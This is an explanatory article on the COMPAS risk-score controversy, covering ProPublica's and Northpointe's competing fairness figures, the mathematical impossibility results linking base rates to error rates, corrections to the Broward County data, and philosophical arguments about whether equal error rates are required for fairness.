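# Fairness trade-offs in criminal-justice risk assessment and the cycle-of-deprivation argument

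## What was the COMPAS dispute of 2016 about?

Criminal-justice risk assessment uses records of earlier cases to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number or category that covers a set period, often two years. Courts, probation services and prisons in several countries use such scores. Since 2016, an American tool named COMPAS has been at the centre of a dispute about what would make a score fair to racial groups with different re-arrest rates. Part of the dispute concerns the cycle-of-deprivation argument, which holds that mistaken high scores are more common in historically deprived communities and do more harm there, and so help to reproduce the deprivation that raised those communities' measured risk. Most of the figures in the dispute come from a single county in Florida.

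### Risk scores and COMPAS

Criminologists and psychologists built risk tools to improve on unaided human judgement, and hundreds now exist. According to *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a designer usually selects factors associated with the outcome, such as age, criminal record or employment, gives each factor points according to the strength of the association, and adds up the points. American courts and agencies consult the totals when deciding on pretrial release, bail, sentences, probation and parole supervision. Judges mostly make the final decision, although Kentucky has automatically released defendants with low scores before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states, including Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin, received risk scores at sentencing.

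COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A private company makes it, which was called Northpointe in 2016 and is now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, pretrial staff complete a questionnaire with the defendant, usually on the day the defendant is jailed or the day after. Some of its 137 items come from criminal records. Others are questions about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, or whether there is much crime in the neighbourhood. Race is not an input to the score.

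Sources disagree about how much of the questionnaire feeds the score. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) interprets the company's documentation to mean that the software condenses the answers into subscales (for the general score, these cover criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse), weights them together with the person's current age and age at first arrest, and adds everything into a raw score. equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), a reply to a different critique, that the risk assessment uses six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs. Outsiders cannot check either account because the formula is a trade secret.

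The software then converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population. A 7 is therefore a rank, not a 70 per cent chance of re-arrest. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### ProPublica's investigation

The dispute began on 23 May 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* by Angwin and colleagues. The article opened with two arrests in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was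 serving eight years for a warehouse break-in.

Two cases reveal little about how a tool behaves on average. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's companion page on method, contains the statistical evidence. The reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, because the county used the score mainly to decide on release before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to the court clerk's criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They counted as a re-arrest only a new criminal offence that led to a jail booking, not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. The follow-up period was two years, as Northpointe's guide specified for the score. The error analysis covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

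To count errors, the reporters had to divide a ten-point scale into two groups. They split it between 4 and 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as "higher risk". They cited Northpointe's guide, which says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Such a cut is a decision threshold, the level of estimated risk at or above which an official treats a person as high risk. The reporters used it here to count errors, and how closely Broward judges followed the scores is a separate question.

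| Defendants | Outcome within two years | Scored 1–4 | Scored 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No re-arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black | Re-arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White | No re-arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White | Re-arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

In this table, a false positive is a person who scored 5 or more and was not re-arrested, and a false negative is a person who scored 4 or less and was re-arrested. The measures in the dispute are all fractions calculated from the counts in the table.

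| Measure | Calculation | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Re-arrests ÷ everyone in the group | 51.43% | 39.36% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone with no re-arrest | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ everyone with a re-arrest | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | Re-arrests among those scored 5–10 ÷ everyone scored 5–10 | 62.97% | 59.13% |

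The equal error rates criterion requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same across groups. (The technical literature also calls this equalized odds, error-rate balance or error parity.) Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be the same, so that people labelled high-risk are re-arrested at the same rate in every group. Calibration is similar to predictive parity but applies to each score separately, so that people who score a 3, for example, are re-arrested at the same rate whatever their group.

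ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had been given a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were re-arrested, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had been given a low score, compared with 28.0 per cent of Black defendants. *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, a set of course notes, recomputes these rates from the public file and gets the same numbers. COMPAS's separate score for violent crime showed a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants. It was also a poor predictor for everyone, since only 20 per cent of the people it marked as higher risk were later arrested for a violent offence.

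The reporters also used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate the link between race and score with prior offences, later re-arrest, age and sex held fixed. In this model, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. This claim is separate from the one about error rates and is less well supported.

### Northpointe's defence

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that COMPAS predicted equally well for Black and white defendants, since roughly 60 per cent of the higher-risk group in each race went on to a new arrest. ProPublica quotes the company as calling the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. These error rates are calculated separately for defendants who were and were not arrested again. Northpointe dismissed them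 as of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice, because a judge who sees a score does not yet know whether the defendant will be arrested again.

In its reply, ProPublica accepted that a higher base rate would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk group, but argued that the score's customers were judges and that defendants it had wrongly marked saw the matter differently. The reply also confused two fractions that are easy to mix up. ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of Black "higher risk" defendants had been misclassified, against 23 per cent of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with *no re-arrest* who had been scored higher risk. Among defendants scored higher risk, 37 per cent of Black and 41 per cent of white defendants had no re-arrest, so by that measure white defendants fared slightly worse.

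Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. The grouping did raise the rate, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that the racial gap was larger in relative terms under a stricter cutoff. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, the false positive rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants.

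In the same response, ProPublica cited likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio divides the chance of a higher-risk score among re-arrested defendants by the chance among the rest, and it was 1.61 for Black and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to be re-arrested than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows the opposite (59 against 63 per cent). The ratio has to be multiplied by each group's overall odds of re-arrest. For Black defendants those odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or about 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent. For white defendants they were 966 to 1,488, or about 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives about 1.45 to 1, or 59 per cent. A higher score was thus weaker evidence that a Black defendant would be re-arrested, but higher-scoring defendants in the two groups were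 re-arrested at similar rates because the groups' base rates differed.

### The criminologists' rejoinder

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a sharper attack in the journal *Federal Probation*. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) accused ProPublica of faulty statistics. Some later accounts attribute the article to Northpointe, but the three worked at a Californian university, a justice-policy institute and the administrative office of the federal courts, and they wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS. They worried that a poorly supported charge of bias would discredit risk tools just when those tools might help to reduce the prison population.

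They made five criticisms. ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, though Northpointe had developed them for people under supervision after their cases were over. It had collapsed the instrument's three risk categories into two. It had treated a difference in average scores as bias. It had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. And it had read meaning into a borderline result (a p-value of 0.0578) in a sample of more than 10,000, where even trivial differences can appear significant.

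The complaint about pretrial defendants seems to me to put too much weight on the designer's intentions. Broward County gave these scales to people awaiting trial, so an audit of the county has to assess the scales as the county used them.

*(Correction: that sentence should begin "The complaint about pretrial defendants puts too much weight on the designer's intentions".)* The complaint about two categories has some force against any particular cutoff, but the decision to detain or release is a choice between two options, so somebody has to draw a line.

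Flores and colleagues then ran the test their field prescribes, using data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. They asked whether defendants with the same score were re-arrested at the same rate in both groups.

| COMPAS category | White defendants re-arrested | Black defendants re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The rates are close, though less so in the low category. Overall accuracy was nearly identical for the two groups. A randomly chosen defendant who was re-arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not 69 per cent of the time among white defendants and 70 per cent of the time among Black defendants. Once a statistical model included the COMPAS score, age and sex, race added no significant information about re-arrest. Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of racial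 bias.

Yet when they recalculated the error rates, they still found a gap between Black and white defendants. With the cutoff between scores of 4 and 5, the false positive rates were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants; with the cutoff between 7 and 8, they were 14 and 5 per cent. Their case against ProPublica therefore depends on the view that such gaps, though real, are the wrong test of bias.

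### The analysis in the Washington Post

In October 2016 four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley explained in the *Washington Post* how both camps could be reading the data correctly. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward cases in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants were re-arrested, and the rates were about as close at the other nine scores. The score also separated people usefully by risk, with the re-arrest rate rising from 22 per cent at the lowest score to 81 per cent at the highest.

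The same data gave false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black and 22 per cent for white defendants. (ProPublica's 45 and 23 per cent came from a slightly larger sample, which included people whose original case the reporters could not identify.) The base rate of re-arrest, 52 per cent for Black and 39 per cent for white defendants, links the two sets of figures. If each risk category has the same re-arrest rate in both groups, the group with the higher overall rate must have a larger share of its members in the higher category. In Broward County, 58 per cent of Black defendants were in that category, against 33 per cent of white defendants. A larger share of Black defendants were therefore placed there and not re-arrested, and because fewer Black defendants avoided re-arrest overall, their false positive rate was higher. Corbett-Davies and colleagues described the imbalance as mathematically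 guaranteed. The next section covers the proof and its exact conditions.

They partly agreed with both sides. They thought a score of 7 should mean the same for everyone, and that raising white defendants' scores to even out the errors would violate equal treatment. But they also took the unequal errors seriously, and suggested changing what follows from a score, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, so that fewer people sit in jail because of a mistake. They also left open whether COMPAS was biased in some other way, since the formula was secret and arrest is an imperfect record of crime.

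### Faults in the published data

ProPublica released its files, and they became a standard test bed for research on fair algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that the reporters had assembled them to audit one tool. Researchers used them much more widely, largely without checking them, and no one published a report of the most serious mistake in them for three years.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. Since the criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Of these people, ProPublica had kept those who had been re-arrested and dropped the rest, which left 998 extra re-arrested defendants in the file. Removing them lowers the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. Northpointe, and Flores and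 colleagues, had used the same files and also missed the mistake.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction does not change the false positive rate, because that rate counts only people who were not re-arrested, and the mistake did not affect them. It barely changes the false negative rate, because the surplus defendants had much the same scores as the other re-arrested defendants. ProPublica's racial comparison therefore still holds. The correction affects Northpointe's case more. With it, a higher-risk score was right only about half the time, and the gap between the races in positive predictive value widens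 from four percentage points to six. The re-arrest rates in the *Washington Post* analysis, including the 60 and 61 per cent at a score of 7, are probably too high because of the same mistake.

The data also have smaller faults. In a random check of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75 per cent matched a person's score to the wrong criminal record. Bao and colleagues add that the two-year window includes arrests made after the original case had closed, whereas a bail decision concerns the period before trial. Both sides' figures therefore measure a somewhat different risk from the one the judge must assess. Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. Data-entry errors could explain these scores, but nobody outside the company can check without the formula.

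Rudin and colleagues cast doubt on one of ProPublica's claims, the 45 per cent figure from its regression. In their reconstruction of COMPAS, a defendant's raw score falls steeply with each year of age up to about 33 and more gently after that. ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three broad age bands, so it may have attributed some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues could not verify their reconstruction, so the figure is doubtful but not refuted. They also built a model that used only age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This shows that a simple, public formula can produce unequal error rates even if it doesn't use race.

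Despite this, researchers still use the COMPAS dataset. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), for example, uses it while describing it as both widely used and widely criticised.

### The disagreement that remained

By the end of 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe had few facts left to dispute. A given COMPAS score corresponded to similar re-arrest rates for Black and white defendants, but among those who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, observed that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) says the disagreement is about what fairness requires, and notes that much of the later technical literature traded off the two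 measures without first asking whether each captures anything fairness requires. ProPublica had appealed to due process and Northpointe to the needs of practitioners, but neither had shown what fairness requires of a court when both sets of figures are correct.

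## Why can a risk score not satisfy every fairness measure at once?

In Broward County, COMPAS had similar predictive values for Black and white defendants but very different error rates. Both facts follow from arithmetic. When two groups have different base rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups all at once. Several researchers proved versions of this in 2016 and 2017, and the shortest proof uses only fractions.

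### Chouldechova's identity

The proof comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have a re-arrest and (1 − p)N people do not. With a false negative rate of FNR, the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people high risk. With a positive predictive value of PPV, each right label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no re-arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

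FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of re-arrest in the group, the second is the number of wrong high-risk labels for each right one, and the third is the share of re-arrested people who were labelled high-risk. The formula holds for any method of sorting people into two categories, including a judge's guesses. It gives the following results for the counts in ProPublica's table.

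| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The difference in base rates accounts for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the gap in false positive rates, depending on which group's base rate is replaced. If the Black group had the white base rate but kept its own PPV and false negative rate, its false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27.5 per cent, which closes 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups. Giving the white group the Black base rate raises its false positive rate to 38 per cent, which closes 15 of the 21 points. With Barenstein's corrected data, the first calculation gives about 25 per cent.

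These substitutions are arithmetic rather than forecasts, because the PPV would probably change too if re-arrests among Black defendants actually fell. We also can't tell from the arithmetic why the base rates differ, or whether arrests measure crime equally well in both groups.

If the PPV is the same in two groups with different base rates, a designer can still equalise one of the error rates, but not both. Suppose that the PPV were 60 per cent and the false positive rate 30 per cent for both races in Broward County. The false negative rate would then have to be 58 per cent for Black defendants and 31 per cent for white defendants, whereas ProPublica found a higher rate for white defendants.

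Chouldechova also connected error rates to punishment. If every high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty among people with no re-arrest differs between groups by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 100 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County with no re-arrest would serve on average 21 days more than white defendants with no re-arrest. Heavier charges and longer records explain only part of this difference. In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the racial gap in false positives remained among people charged with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences.

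### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns labels, which exist only after somebody has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They treated a score as a probability between 0 and 1 and considered three conditions:

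- Calibration within groups: in each group, 60 per cent of the people with a score of 0.6 have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions resemble equal false positive and false negative rates, but they compare average scores instead of the shares of people above or below a cutoff. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate or the available information permits perfect prediction.

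The proof starts by adding up the scores in one group. If the scores are calibrated, their sum equals the number of people with the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. Write x for the average score of people without the outcome and y for the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only when prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. With the Broward base rates, if re-arrested people of both races had an average score of 0.60, the average for people who were not re-arrested would have to be 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

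Neither exception helps a court much. Nobody can predict re-arrest perfectly. If base rates are equal, a tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but it would be useless, and a more informative tool might still predict better for one group than for the other. Accepting a score that only comes close to meeting the conditions doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is possible only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

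A designer can equalize error rates by giving up calibration. McNamara (2019) shows in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that when error rates are equal, the gap between the shares of each group labelled high-risk equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate (1 − FNR) and the false positive rate. For Black and white defendants together, COMPAS had a true positive rate of 65 per cent and a false positive rate of 35 per cent. If those rates had applied to each race separately, the 12-point gap in base rates would have led to a gap of less than 4 points in higher-risk labels. The actual gap was 24 points, so equal error rates would have changed many people's labels.

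The conflict between these measures is mathematical. It is also a moral conflict only if fairness requires all of them, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

### An earlier round of the same debate

Psychologists who studied educational tests had encountered this problem about 45 years earlier. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace their research to the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether admission and employment tests discriminated. In the 1960s, Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for a subgroup, a definition close to calibration. Critics such as Robert Thorndike objected that this definition ignored the different error rates that arise when groups have different base rates.

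In 1971 Richard Darlington rewrote the competing definitions as correlations. Cleary's definition requires the correlation between group and score to equal the correlation between group and outcome divided by the correlation between score and outcome. A rival definition, which allows group membership no effect on the score once the outcome is fixed, requires it to equal the product of those two correlations. If group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and score and outcome at 0.5, the correlation between group and score must be 0.4 under Cleary's definition and 0.1 under the rival one. The two definitions agree only if the score predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. These are also the exceptions in the 2016 theorem, although Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's formulas also require normally distributed variables.

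Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and other researchers proposed equality of both error rates in 1976. The work then largely stopped, after several of its leaders concluded that choosing between definitions was a question of values that statistics could not settle. Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for deciding whether a test was fair.

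### Why calibrated scores can produce unequal labels

A perfectly calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, although Northpointe and its defenders used the two terms almost interchangeably. A group's PPV is an average of the re-arrest rates at all the scores above the threshold, so it depends on how the group's members are spread over those scores.

Suppose that 200 people in each of two groups are labelled high-risk because their calibrated scores are at or above 0.5. In one group, 100 of them score 0.5 and 100 score 0.8, so 130 are re-arrested, or 65 per cent. In the other, 150 score 0.5 and 50 score 0.8, so 115 are re-arrested, or 57.5 per cent. The high-risk label therefore has a different positive predictive value (PPV) in each group, even though each score means the same in both. Chouldechova treated equal PPV as a consequence of calibration in the 2016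 version of the paper, but corrected this in the 2017 version. The inference is valid only when the score takes just two values.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact way to meet a strict form of predictive parity, in which high-risk and low-risk labels must each have the same re-arrest rate in every group. For each group, the method finds the pairs of re-arrest rates, one for each label, that a rule based on the score could produce. From the pairs possible in every group, it picks the one with the least harmful errors. Achieving that pair usually requires some randomness in at least one group, so two people with the same score may receive different labels by lot.

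On the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule of this kind labels every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more as high risk. No single cutoff works for white defendants (the nearest is 6), so the method has to use a lottery as well. The loss of accuracy can be small. In a test on American credit scores, accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. But the rule uses race and chance to decide who counts as high risk, and a judge would probably struggle to explain either to a defendant. The error rates still differ. With many groups, there may be no pair of rates that every group can reach.

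### How much unfairness is left to distribute

The original theorems establish that some disparity must remain, without giving its size. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an exact equation. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. For two groups, here Black and white defendants, the equation is

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (Black share of people with a re-arrest − Black share of people without one)

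Imbalance is the average gap between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the average gap between the groups' re-arrest rates among people with the same score. Both averages give more weight to outcomes and scores where the two groups are well mixed. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, which implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

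The equation also applies to a tool with two labels, and ProPublica's table contains the necessary counts. Using each label's overall re-arrest rate as its score (0.62 for higher risk and 0.32 for low) gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Giving every defendant the average score would raise the error only slightly, to 0.249. Black defendants made up 66.3 per cent of people with a re-arrest and 54.7 per cent of the rest, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of 0.226 × 0.116, or about 0.026.

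Unequal error rates account for 56 per cent of this budget, and unequal re-arrest rates within the labels for the other 44 per cent. The second share is larger than Northpointe's defence suggests, because that defence rested on the higher-risk label. Most of the share comes from the low-risk label, where 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants were re-arrested. When its scale was split into low and higher risk, COMPAS did not meet either side's standard.

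Elzayn and Goldin also trained their own models on the COMPAS data. As they gave the models more information, both error and total disparity fell. Standard techniques for making a model fairer mostly replaced one kind of disparity with another, and they increased total disparity when they made predictions worse. They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together.

That is true of the total, but disparities in opposite directions cancel out in it, so a more accurate model could still widen the particular gap that people care about. The equation also can't be used to decide which disparity is worse. Elzayn and Goldin use an artificial example to show that the conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Court tools mostly predict yes-or-no outcomes, so this result is of little help to their designers.

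### Weaker conditions and overlapping groups

Another response is to treat equal error rates as a requirement of fairness and look for some part of calibration that is compatible with them. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning, which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. If a quarter of a group will be re-arrested and every member scores above 0.25, the tool overestimates the group's overall risk and violates Spanning.

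One of their examples has two groups of three people. One person in the first group and two in the second will be re-arrested. The tool gives those three people a score of 2/3 and everyone else 1/3. Among people with the same outcome, the average score is the same in both groups, and the base rates (1/3 and 2/3) lie within the range of scores. But the tool is not calibrated, because everyone who scores 2/3 is re-arrested, rather than two-thirds of them.

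This example is limited because the scores separate the two kinds of people without error, so simply relabelling them would give perfect predictions. In another of their examples, the tool misses half of the people with the outcome in each group but raises no false alarms. The two conditions can therefore both hold for an imperfect tool.

Spanning, however, is a very weak requirement. A designer could satisfy it by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1. Nielsen and Stewart reply that arbitrary scores would usually upset the error rates, and that they mean Spanning as one requirement among several. But Spanning does not ensure that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, which was Northpointe's reason for caring about calibration.

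This section has so far divided the population only by race, but people also differ in sex, age and neighbourhood. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) examines what happens when a single fairness measure must hold across all such divisions. Calibration then requires perfect prediction. A single person can count as a group, and that group's base rate is either 0 or 1, so a calibrated score must be 0 or 1 and correct. Equal error rates across every possible grouping require everyone with the same outcome to have the same score, so the tool must either separate the two outcomes perfectly or give everyone the same score. Allowing small departures from either measure relaxes these requirements only slightly.

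Stewart argues that history and circumstances determine which groups matter for fairness, and that problems can arise with very few groups. This is a response to the objection that fairness concerns only some groups and that few people would worry about a group of one. In one example with seven people, two-thirds of those who score 2/3 have the outcome among Black people, white people, men and women, so the scores are calibrated for race and for sex. But the only Black woman has the outcome, so the tool underestimates the risk for Black women, and it overestimates the risk for Black men and white women. Checking calibration for each combination of race and sex avoids this, because a score calibrated for all four combinations is also calibrated for each race and each sex. However, these groups contain fewer people, and a useful score that is calibrated for all of them may not exist.

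### Rare violence

The base rate also limits how often a high-risk label can be right, even with only one group. This matters most for violent crime, the outcome that courts most want to prevent. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the share of American defendants arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most places. The relevant formula is Chouldechova's identity rearranged:

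PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

For a label to be right half the time, the left-hand side must be 1, so the likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) must equal (1 − p)/p. The required ratio is 19 at a base rate of 5 per cent, 32 at 3 per cent and 49 at 2 per cent. Existing tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6.

Pollanen estimates that COMPAS's violence score in Broward County labelled as high risk 39.6 per cent of the people who later had a violent arrest and 9.2 per cent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 defendants will have a violent arrest, the tool labels 12 of the 30 and 89 of the other 970 as high risk. Only 12 of the 101 high-risk labels are correct, so a court that detained everyone with the label would hold between eight and nine people for each one who would have had a violent arrest.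 The table gives the results per 1,000 defendants at several base rates.

| Base rate of violent re-arrest | Right high-risk labels | Wrong high-risk labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward data) | 69 | 76 | 47% |
| 5% | 20 | 87 | 18% |
| 3% | 12 | 89 | 12% |
| 2% | 8 | 90 | 8% |

Rescaling the scores does not help, since it leaves people in the same order of risk. A stricter threshold can raise the likelihood ratio, but at a 3 per cent base rate the threshold would have to be so strict that the tool would miss most of the people it was meant to find.

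The best objection is that judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so the base rate among those released understates the risk among all defendants. Pollanen accepts that the true rate may be higher, but doubling it from 3 to 6 per cent only reduces the necessary likelihood ratio from 32 to 16. The lower rows of the table are more open to doubt because they apply a likelihood ratio from one Florida county, with a broad definition of violence, to places with a narrower one, where a tool might do better or worse. It would have to do several times better before most of its high-risk labels were right. Even with equal error rates across groups, a tool could still be wrong about most of the people it labelled dangerous.

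## Why do some philosophers reject equal error rates as a test of fairness?

The philosophers Long and Hedden deny that fairness requires equal error rates. Long asks what complaint a wrongly labelled person could reasonably make. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes an imaginary predictor that seems perfectly fair but has unequal error rates. If either philosopher is right, the gap ProPublica found is not in itself an injustice, although it may be a sign of one.

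### Long's grading example

A teacher marks final papers, each of which deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but 80 per cent of the Bs in each section are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, including 2 to papers that deserved an A, and 20 Bs in Section 2, including 4 to papers that deserved an A. If an undeserved B counts as a false positive, the false positive rate is 2 out of 20 (10 per cent) in Section 1 and 4 out of 10 (40 per cent) in Section 2.

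Long imagines Filbert, a student in Section 2 who wrote an A paper but got a B. Filbert complains that the marking was unfair to his section, because A students there were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks he can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section, since the teacher used one rubric and 20 per cent of Bs were wrong in each section. Long then supposes that the teacher marks Section 1 more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, of which 3 are wrong. Only 75 per cent of Bs in Section 1 are now correct, so Filbert should prefer to be in Section 2. Yet Section 2 still has the higher false positive rate, with 40 per cent of A papers wrongly given a B, against 15 per cent in Section 1.

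Long's "no-preference argument" generalises from Filbert's case. It has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to another group, they cannot base a complaint of procedural unfairness on it.
3. If no member of a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.

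Long concludes that unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to the members of a group.

### Testing the premises

Whether Filbert has a reason to prefer Section 1 depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine him there. If his paper and the teacher's reading of it stay the same, he gets a B in either section. But if we know only that he wrote an A paper, he has a reason to move, because an A paper had a 40 per cent chance of a B in Section 2 and a 10 per cent chance in Section 1. Long's figure of 20 per cent is the chance that a B is wrong once the teacher has given it, not the chance that an A paper gets a B.

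The example also contains an inequality that Long does not discuss. An A is wrong 10 per cent of the time in Section 1 (2 out of 20) and 40 per cent of the time in Section 2 (4 out of 10), so only the Bs are equally reliable. A teacher who judged every paper on its merits would normally misjudge A papers equally often in both sections, so Filbert could fairly ask why that did not happen. The A papers in Section 2 may have been closer to the borderline, and Long's example works if that detail is added.

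Long's best defence is Northpointe's point that a judge does not yet know who will be re-arrested, and so can only treat people alike when the evidence suggests they pose the same risk. This point makes the premise about preference plausible for courts. It also assumes that fairness depends on the evidence at the time and not on the outcome, which is much of what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

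A person may have a complaint about how their group is treated even if they would not prefer to belong to another group. Suppose a state excused one ethnic group from jury service because officials thought its members were unreliable. A member who disliked jury service would not want to change groups, but could still object. Long could answer that the member is objecting to the insult, not to the unequal rate of service.

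The final premise limits the argument to procedures and individuals. A community might bear too large a share of a system's mistakes even if none of its members could fault the procedure. Long also accepts that unequal harm from mistakes can justify different thresholds.

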